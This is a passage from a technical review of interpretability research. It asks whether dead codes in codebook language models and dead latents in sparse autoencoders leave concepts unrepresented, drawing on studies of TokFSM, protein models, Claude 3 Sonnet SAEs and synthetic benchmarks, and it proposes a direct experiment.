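This supports the idea that surplus codes help, but only indirectly, because the surplus codes in that experiment were not necessarily dead. If the result also holds for dead codes, a codebook that ends with 1,000 live codes out of 10,000 may expose more concepts than one that started with 1,000. Deleting the dead codes after training would then be harmless on the data used to count them, but leaving them out from the start could reduce the number of concepts the codebook exposes.

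### TokFSM: were there more concepts to find?

Researchers can check the third premise in TokFSM because they know much of what the model has to represent: 10 digits, 100 states and 686 combinations of a state and the digit that follows it.

The first MLP codebook is the clearest case against treating dead codes as missing concepts. As described earlier, its block appears to receive only the current token, so its 11 live codes are about as many as it could use. The vocabulary file in taufeeque's *TokFSM_k1_codebook_model* supports this, listing exactly 11 tokens (the ten digits and an end-of-text marker). Position information shouldn't add further inputs, because the model follows the design of *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), an open language model whose rotary position embeddings act only inside attention. If this inference from the architecture is right, the other 9,989 codes had no inputs left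 to represent.

In the three later MLP blocks, which do have states to represent, between 90% and 98% of the codes are dead. Even so, the Stanford AI Lab reports that almost every state got its own code. These codes also affect the output. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active MLP codes with those for a different state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to that state. Replacing the codes in only one MLP block had a much smaller effect, so the model stores each state in several places. Collapse therefore seems to have made the 100 states very little harder for a reader to identify.

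Tamkin and colleagues call an individual code pure if it activates on only one state or one combination of a state and a digit. Purity is very high in the earliest layer they highlight but falls in later layers, where states with similar next tokens tend to share a code.

In the last MLP block, inputs must share codes because 247 live codes have to cover 786 states and combinations, an average of more than three per code. The block's output affects only the next-token prediction, so giving separate codes to inputs that lead to the same prediction has little benefit. If the machine's successors are random, about 60% of the state-plus-digit combinations leave only one possible next digit. Those roughly 400 combinations need just ten different predictions. Counting the remaining cases the same way gives about 200 distinct predictions for all 786 inputs, which is close to the number of live codes.

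The match could be partly luck, since attention heads also contribute to the prediction. But it suggests that the last block did not need to distinguish many of the merged concepts. Reviving the block's dead codes might then increase the number of active codes without making the model more likely to separate those concepts.

The second and third MLP blocks are harder to explain this way. Each has more than 786 live codes and about 9,000 dead ones, enough to keep every state and combination separate. Given how much the codebooks reduced accuracy, some of the dead codes could probably have represented useful distinctions.

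The list of known concepts is also incomplete. Tamkin and colleagues found attention codes that respond to any state beginning with a particular digit, or to the tokens that come after state 44. A person can name both properties, but neither is on the list of 796 digits, states and combinations. Even for this small artificial task, nobody has a full count of the concepts the model could use, so nobody can say exactly how many are missing.

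### Dead latents as a sign that the dictionary is large enough

Early work on SAEs suggested almost the opposite of the third premise. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* trained small SAEs on artificial data with known features. Latents almost never died when the dictionary was no larger than the number of true features, but they began to die when the dictionary was too large or the L1 penalty too strong. Dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary still recovered nearly all the features, so Conjecture proposed using the first appearance of dead latents to find the right dictionary size.

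Dead latents in a language model's SAE do not necessarily mean that no concepts remain to be found, because latents also die for reasons unrelated to the number of concepts, such as a large shared offset in the activations. The 34-million-latent SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet was 65% dead, yet *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites that work as evidence that even extremely wide SAEs still miss features. The third premise is therefore more plausible for large language models than for the first MLP block of TokFSM.

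Even if every latent were live, some might not represent a concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs with as many latents as there were true features (3,200 in a 100-dimensional space) and the correct number of active latents. Three common designs explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in the simpler version of the test. When some features were more common than others, every design recovered only the most common ones.

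Rare concepts are therefore likely to be overrepresented among the missing ones. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) makes the same point about SAEs trained on general text, which can miss specialist concepts because they seldom occur in the training data. Even an SAE with few dead latents may lack a particular rare concept.

### Readable codes disappear faster than capacity

Dead codes reduce how much information a codebook can pass on, but by much less than they reduce the number of codes a person can read. With *C* live codes and *k* selected per token, the most a codebook can transmit is

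$$\log_2 \binom{C}{k}$$

bits. Suppose 90% of 10,000 codes die.

| Codes selected (*k*) | Bits with 10,000 live codes | Bits with 1,000 live codes | Capacity left | Codes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 75% | 10% |
| 8 | 91 | 64 | 71% | 10% |
| 100 | 803 | 464 | 58% | 10% |

A tenfold drop in live codes reduces capacity by about log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for each code selected. With *k* = 8, the remaining 1,000 codes can still form about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ different sets. That is far more than the number of concepts in any language model, but a person who reads codes one at a time has only 1,000 to read.

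The model could therefore keep many concepts by representing them as combinations of codes. In an example from Tamkin and colleagues, codes 1 and 2 together represent happiness, while codes 1 and 3 together represent cars, so someone who studied code 1 alone would find a confusing mixture. Tamkin and colleagues argue that selecting codes by cosine similarity makes such elaborate schemes difficult, but they suggest checking whether uninterpretable codes in their larger models regularly fire together to represent one concept.

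These capacities are upper limits. A codebook reaches them only if it uses every set of codes equally often, but real codebooks use a few codes very frequently. Many sets may also be impossible to select, because no activation has those codes as its closest by angle.

On TokFSM, a model with fewer codes can be more accurate if it selects more of them at once. A model with 2,000 codes per codebook and *k* = 4 follows the finite-state machine's rules at 76% of steps, compared with 64% for the model with 10,000 codes and *k* = 1. The smaller codebook can transmit up to 39 bits and the larger one only 13. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that individual codes have captured the concepts a model uses.

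### Where a missing concept goes in an SAE

A concept without a latent stays in the language model, which still uses the original activation. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, the activations contained information that the best SAE captured less well. Simple classifiers trained directly on the activations detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score of 0.97 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), while the SAE's latents scored about 0.88.

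Part of what an SAE misses ends up in its reconstruction error. If an SAE has no latent for a concept's direction, the error will contain that direction whenever the concept occurs, so a fixed linear map from the activation should predict part of the error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested this on SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Linear maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE.

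Engels and colleagues found that, in the middle layers they studied, the predictable part of the SAE's error shrank as SAEs grew wider, while the rest stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity. They infer that the concepts the SAE has not yet learned are mostly in the predictable part. They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error, and the one trained on the unpredictable part had latents that were less interpretable. Reviving dead latents could therefore recover some of what an SAE misses, but probably not all of it.

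A missing concept can also mix into the latents for other concepts, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features, A and B, where B occurs only with A and accompanies it 20% of the time. Ideally the latent would represent A alone, but it also contained B at about a quarter of A's strength.

Squared error explains this result. Write the activations as (1, 0) for A alone and (1, 1) for both, and ignore the biases. When A is present, the best single direction is the leading eigenvector of the average outer product,

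$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is proportional to (1, 0.24). Using the pure direction (1, 0) gives an average squared error of 0.20, while the mixed direction lowers it to 0.15. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because adding B to the latent doesn't make it fire more often.

The SAE's decoder bias can also absorb a missing concept. When A and B were independent, the latent represented A correctly, but the decoder bias pointed toward B with a length of 0.2, equal to B's frequency. So the SAE added a little of B to every reconstruction, whether or not B was present.

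Chanin and colleagues also measured hedging on Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and checking how much the existing latents shifted along the new directions. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536. If hedging depends on the number of live latents, an SAE with 16,384 latents, three quarters of them dead, would mix concepts about as much as one with 4,096. Dead latents would then leave concepts out and also make the live latents less precise. However, these experiments varied total width, not the share of dead latents.

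Reviving dead latents could reduce hedging but increase feature absorption, which gets worse as SAEs get wider. For example, a latent for US cities may stop firing on New York once another latent represents New York specifically. The general latent still looks readable, but it has exceptions that a reader may not notice.

### Where it goes in a codebook model

A codebook model has no unmodified copy of the activation to fall back on. If a concept has no code of its own, there are four possibilities.

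A concept can share a code with others, as states in the later layers of TokFSM do. The codebook in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* also has codes that mix categories. Its label purity, which measures how consistently a code's tokens come from texts with the same label, averages between 0.60 and 0.76. Some individual codes are much purer, such as one for the word "entertainment" in positive film reviews, which has a purity of 0.97.

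A concept can be spread over several codes, as video games are over 18. When Tamkin and colleagues switched on all 18 while leaving the other selected codes in place, the share of generated texts about video games rose from 2.5% to 55%. When they filled all eight places in each of the four heads with copies of a topic code, the share rose to 75%. Someone who found only one of the 18 codes would have an incomplete picture of how the model represents the topic.

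A concept without its own code can bypass the codebook, because the residual stream carries information past every bottleneck. If only the attention heads have codebooks, the model can also compute freely in its MLP blocks. On TokFSM, such a model with *k* = 1 follows the machine's rules at 96.4% of steps, almost as often as the model without codebooks. Adding MLP codebooks lowers this to 64%, though the two models also differ in codebook size. The model with codebooks only on attention may therefore rely on distinctions that none of its codes represent. When every head and MLP block has a codebook, everything in the residual stream except the original token embeddings comes from selected codes, so a concept without its own code can be represented only by combinations of codes.

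**The model loses the concept.** On Wikipedia text, a model with MLP codebooks and *k* = 100 predicts 42.5% of tokens correctly, compared with 50.5% without codebooks. On TinyStories, the same kind of codebook does not reduce accuracy, which is 59.5% with codebooks and 59.3% without. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many codes are live in these models, so it is unclear how much of the drop on Wikipedia comes from dead codes.

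A concept that a codebook model has lost is harder to detect than one an SAE has missed. Researchers can look for a concept missing from an SAE in its reconstruction error, or train a classifier on the original activations to detect it. The same methods may find nothing in a codebook model because the concept is no longer there. Researchers would have to compare the codebook model with the model it was fine-tuned from, for example by training the same classifier on both.

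## Counting readable concepts when more units are live

If dead units correspond to missing concepts, reviving them should increase the number of concepts a reader can find. Several experiments measure both live units and concepts, but most also change something besides the number of live units.

### Known protein concepts

Simon and colleagues counted concepts most directly. They trained TopK SAEs with *k* = 16 on layer 24 of the protein model ESM3, with and without mean-centering, and tested them on 187 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. For every latent and concept, they trained a simple classifier to predict the concept from that latent alone, using 10,000 random protein sequences. They counted a concept as captured if at least one latent reached an F1 score above 0.7, so duplicate latents don't inflate the count.

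| Latents | Concepts without centering | Concepts with centering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 | 39 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 | 52 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 | 54 |

Without centering, four times as many latents captured only 12 more concepts. The smallest centered SAE captured more than the largest uncentered one.

Centering keeps latents live, but that probably accounts for only part of the gain. In a related experiment on the same layer, with 8,192 latents and *k* = 64, about three quarters of the uncentered SAE's latents were dead after training. If the rate was similar at *k* = 16, the largest uncentered SAE had about 2,000 live latents, roughly as many as the smallest centered SAE has in total. The uncentered SAE captured 73 concepts and the centered one captured 100, so by this estimate about half of the 54-concept gain remains when the live counts are equal. But a lower *k* tends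 to leave more latents dead. If that happened here, the live count would explain more of the gain.

Centering also changes what the live latents respond to. Without it, some of them fire on nearly every input and so don't help distinguish concepts. On artificial data with a strong offset, Simon and colleagues matched each true direction to the most similar latent. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without.

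A third version of the protein experiment applied layer normalization to each activation and rescaled the result, instead of centering. This lowered the share of dead latents from about 75% to about 20%, but even with thousands more live latents, the SAE captured fewer concepts than the one trained on untreated activations. This may be because layer normalization doesn't remove the shared offset.

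Simon and colleagues chose the 187 concepts from 833 because they had already reached an F1 score above 0.3 in earlier work on another protein model, ESM2. The comparison between SAEs is still fair, but the best SAE probably captures a smaller share of all concepts than the 127 out of 187 it captures here.

They also used a monosemanticity score, which doesn't need a list of concepts. It uses a separate model to measure how similar the inputs that most strongly activate a latent are to one another. With 8,192 latents and *k* = 64, centering raised the number of latents scoring above zero from about 1,500 to about 5,000, but only doubled the number scoring above 0.5. Almost all the centered SAE's latents were live, so around 3,000 of them fired on inputs with no measurable similarity. On the image model DINOv3, almost no latents had a meaningful score without centering, while most scored above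 zero with it.

### How common a concept must be

Templeton and colleagues provide the best evidence that live latents matter in a large language model. They searched their three SAEs for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. For each concept, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt naming it and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each latent from the text that activated it, and a person judged whether the explanation was mainly about the concept or some part of it.

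Templeton and colleagues found that common concepts were more likely to have a latent than rare ones. The probability passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. When they rescaled frequency by the live count, the curves of probability against frequency nearly coincided for the three SAEs.

| Total latents | Live latents | Concept frequency for a 50% chance of a latent | Chance that 10 million tokens contain no instance |
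|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 1.03 million | about one in 1 million | less than 0.01% |
| 4.19 million | 2.7 million | about one in 2.7 million | 2% |
| 33.6 million | 12 million | about one in 12 million | 43% |

If this pattern is causal, making all 33.6 million latents in the largest SAE live would lower the threshold from about one in 12 million to one in 34 million. Templeton and colleagues speculate that Zipf's law may explain the pattern. Under that law, the concept ranked *n*th by frequency is *n* times rarer than the most common one, so the number of concepts above the threshold would grow in proportion to the number of live latents. The SAE could then represent about 2.8 times as many concepts.

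There are two reasons to doubt that reviving latents would have this effect. First, some latents counted as dead may already represent rare concepts, since a 10-million-token sample often contains no instance of a concept whose frequency is near the largest SAE's threshold.

The second reason is a lack of training data. Templeton and colleagues point out that an SAE may need a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, which would make the required data proportional to the number of latents. A revived latent would then have too few examples of the missing concept to learn it. Their three SAEs differ in width as well as in live count, so comparing them doesn't show whether concepts are missing for lack of latents or lack of examples.

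Some additional live latents divide a topic that already had a latent. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The latents in the larger SAEs are more specific, so they may still be useful to a reader. Others cover new concepts. In the same part of the dictionary, the two larger SAEs also have latents for earthquakes, which have no counterpart in the smallest.

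Even the largest SAE is incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. Combinations of latents may still identify the other boroughs. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City without a dedicated latent.

### Rare features after resampling

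On artificial data, researchers can check every feature. Vafaii and colleagues trained SAEs on data from the SynthSAEBench generator, which used 16,384 known features. They gave each SAE the same number of latents, enough for one per feature, and compared three standard designs with versions meant to keep more latents active.

The modified JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs used resampling, which pointed replaced latents toward what the SAE failed to reconstruct. The modified BatchTopK SAEs used a rule called MinFire, which reserves a place in every batch for each latent's strongest positive activation before selecting other activations for the remaining places. The modified BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs kept their auxiliary losses.

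The table gives two measures of recovery, both with a maximum of 1. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the learned directions match the true ones. Rare F1 measures how well latents detect the rarest quarter of the features.

| SAE | Dead latents | MCC | Rare F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, standard | 1,672 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 504 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| JumpReLU, standard | 8,092 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
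| JumpReLU, modified | 367 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Matryoshka, standard | 5,159 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 495 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

When modified, all three designs ended with fewer dead latents and recovered far more rare features. The standard results are averages over three runs, while the modified results come from single runs. The modified versions also lowered the learning rate near the end of training and used a different number of active latents per example, so the gains can't all be attributed to revival.

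The increase in live latents can directly explain only a small part of BatchTopK's improvement. The modified version had 1,168 more live latents, or 7% of the dictionary. Suppose MCC is an average over latents, each matched to a different feature. Even if every revived latent went from no match to a perfect one, MCC would rise by only 0.07, but it rose by 0.28. Most of the improvement must then have come from latents that were already live. In the JumpReLU SAE, revived latents made up 47% of the dictionary, enough in principle to account for the whole increase of 0.38.

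The modified BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs had almost the same number of dead latents, yet their rare F1 scores were 0.59 and 0.85, respectively. An ordinary ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty had 149 dead latents on average, fewer than any SAE in the table, but its rare F1 was 0.52.

Vafaii and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions in the data, using SAEs with 4,096 latents. In the most crowded setting, with 256 dimensions, a JumpReLU SAE had about 1,200 dead latents and a BatchTopK SAE about 160. The JumpReLU SAE still recovered directions better, with an MCC of 0.56 against 0.49. With 1,536 dimensions, a ReLU SAE and a JumpReLU SAE had no dead latents, but their MCCs were 0.60 and 0.74 respectively.

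A live latent can also miss a rare feature because infrequent activation slows its learning. In the benchmark, the most common feature has a probability of 0.4 and the rarest 0.0005, a ratio of 800. If the latents fired at those rates and their activity were held fixed, ordinary gradient descent would take at least 800 times as long to remove a given fraction of the error in the slowest direction as in the fastest. A similarly idealized calculation for the Adam optimizer gives a factor of at least 28.

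They designed an SAE called BeFOND to compensate for this by rescaling the updates. It also replaces the encoder with a repeated calculation in which overlapping latents compete to explain the input. Across three runs, it averaged less than one dead latent and a rare F1 of 0.95. Another design, which chooses latents one at a time, averaged only two dead latents, but its rare F1 was 0.82. The two designs therefore differed considerably in how well they recovered rare features, although both used almost the whole dictionary.

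### A large difference with every latent live

Naihin and Stambler compared two SAEs that had almost no dead latents. Each had 65,536 latents and was trained with AuxK on activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B over 500 million tokens. One scored latents by the ordinary inner product and the other by a version of cosine similarity. Both explained 77% of the variance in the activations.

They then tested whether single latents matched human-labeled concepts. For each label in eight text-classification datasets, they selected the latent that predicted it best and measured the accuracy of a classifier using only that latent. Average accuracy was 66.7% with inner products and 81.3% with cosine scoring, a gain of 14.6 percentage points. The gains were largest for identifying natural and programming languages, and without those tasks the average gain was 9.1 points. On sentiment, the inner-product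 SAE was 3.5 points more accurate.

To find the source of the gain, Naihin and Stambler paired latents across the two SAEs that fired on the same tokens and had similar decoder directions. Only 8,661 of the inner-product SAE's latents had a partner. When both SAEs could use only paired latents, the difference in accuracy fell to 2 points. In the inner-product SAE, 86% of the unpaired latents' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors. Naihin and Stambler conclude that this SAE used most of its latents for vector length and never learned many of the concepts in the test.

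Another of their experiments complicates that conclusion. When they switched how a trained SAE scored latents, without changing its weights, probing accuracy moved to match the new scoring rule. If the inner-product SAE improves this much without further training, its directions must already have contained much of the information about the labeled concepts. The scoring rule may have hidden the concepts by making latents fire on the wrong tokens. A reader who sees a latent only through the examples that activate it would then find the concepts about as hard to recognize as if the directions lacked them.

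The typical latent was no easier to read, despite the better probing accuracy. Naihin and Stambler sampled 1,000 latents from each SAE, asked a language model to describe them, and tested whether the descriptions predicted when the latents fired. About 20% passed with inner products and 19% with cosine scoring, although almost all the latents in both dictionaries were live. The failures could partly reflect poor descriptions, and latents that fail may represent something the test cannot detect.

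The gain also varied by model. It was only 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B, and it disappeared in the deeper layers of models that use ordinary layer normalization. Eight datasets cover a small part of what a language model represents, and average accuracy is not a count of concepts. Still, the experiment shows that two SAEs with equal numbers of live latents and equally good reconstructions can differ greatly in how well they expose labeled concepts.

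A larger dictionary does not necessarily raise this score much. Vafaii and colleagues tested single latents from Gemma-2-2B SAEs on 113 classification tasks. Increasing a BatchTopK SAE from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents raised accuracy only from 76.7% to 77.3%. The score uses only the best latent for each task, so it would miss added concepts outside the task list.

### What people can read from codebooks

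For codebooks, the evidence is about how useful the active codes are. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* presents a method that assigns each word's activation in a lower layer to one of 400 codes and trains a decoder to predict the activations in a higher layer. Human annotators tried to infer the language model's predictions from visualizations of the resulting concepts. They were right 78% of the time, compared with 54% for concepts from a clustering method. Language models acting as judges also ranked the codebook's concepts first in 66.7% of comparisons.

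The paper also tests whether the codes matter to a classifier. For each text, it finds the word that most influenced the language model's prediction, looks up that word's code and removes the code's direction from the representation of the whole text. A larger loss of accuracy suggests that the concept is more important. The table gives the accuracy on film reviews after the removal.

| Method | RoBERTa | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 3B |
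|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 63% | 78% | 78% | 67% |
| Single-layer codebook | 6% | 76% | 80% | 61% |
| Cross-layer SAE | 44% | 47% | 91% | 87% |
| Cross-layer codebook | 6% | 53% | 79% | 61% |

Removing the cross-layer codebook's codes caused the largest drop in accuracy in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, more than for any other method. But the size of the drop varied widely. On news articles, accuracy fell by 86% for RoBERTa and by less than 2% for Llama.

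In the most dramatic result, accuracy on film reviews was 6% after the code's direction was removed. Film reviews have only two labels, so a classifier with no information would be right about half the time, and 6% means that the removal usually reversed the prediction. This effect may not be specific to that code, because the codes for RoBERTa's film reviews point in similar directions, and removing almost any of them might remove a large component that all the activations share. Comparing the chosen code with other codes and with random directions would test whether the effect belongs to a particular concept.

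The human result is good evidence that people can use the codes, but it doesn't show whether more live codes would help, because it compares the codebook with clustering rather than with the same codebook at lower utilization. On film reviews, at least 53% of the codes were live. A reader could do well with those codes even if many concepts had no code, because the task covers only the concepts that influence one classifier's decisions.

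*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* comes closer to testing the effect of revival by comparing versions with and without restarts, but it doesn't report how many codes are live in the version without them. The comparison also measures how strongly each concept affects the prediction, which could improve even if the number of distinct concepts did not increase.

### Full codebooks with little variety

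A codebook can use every code and still vary in only a few ways. Research on audio codebooks in May 2026 found 100% utilization but only about four effective dimensions. A common way to calculate effective dimension is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the code vectors along their *i*th principal direction. If the codes vary equally along four directions and not at all along the others, the result is 4, however many codes there are.

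A codebook with four dimensions can represent more than four concepts. Six distinguishable positions along each dimension would give 6⁴, or 1,296, positions, so a codebook of 1,024 codes could give each code its own position and use them all. But the codes would be different mixtures of the same four properties. For example, someone who expected a thousand separate sounds from the utilization figure might instead find many variations in pitch and loudness.

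Utilization also doesn't measure whether a code keeps the same meaning. A 2024 study of codebooks in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by acting in an environment, found that the codes were inconsistent. If a code activates for a tree in one situation and an enemy in another, it counts as live, but a reader can't match it to a single concept. Reviving more codes would not fix this and could add more codes with the same problem.

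### The experiment still to be done

None of these studies changes only the number of dead codes in a language model and then counts the concepts that people can find. The protein experiment counts concepts, but centering also changes the latents that were already live. The rare-feature experiment changes the learning rate and sparsity along with the number of dead latents. Bouchacourt and Brison's comparison of SAEs with and without AuxK better isolates the effect of reviving dead latents, but it measures the quality of medical search results instead of counting concepts.

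A direct test could train several codebook models like that of Tamkin and colleagues, with the same number of codes, *k* and training data. Researchers would vary only how often dead codes restart, and repeat each setting with several random seeds. They would then count the live codes on a large sample and check which concepts the codes detect from a list chosen before training that includes rare ones. As in the protein experiment, each concept would count once, however many codes detected it.

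Two further checks would make the result easier to interpret. People should try to name a random sample of codes without knowing which model each came from, since a fixed list will miss unexpected concepts. Researchers should also compare the codes that were live without restarts with their closest counterparts in the model with restarts. If the concept count rises because those codes become easier to read, restarts helped by training the already live codes better. If it rises because formerly dead codes detect concepts that no code detected before, the model had been missing those concepts because the codes were dead.
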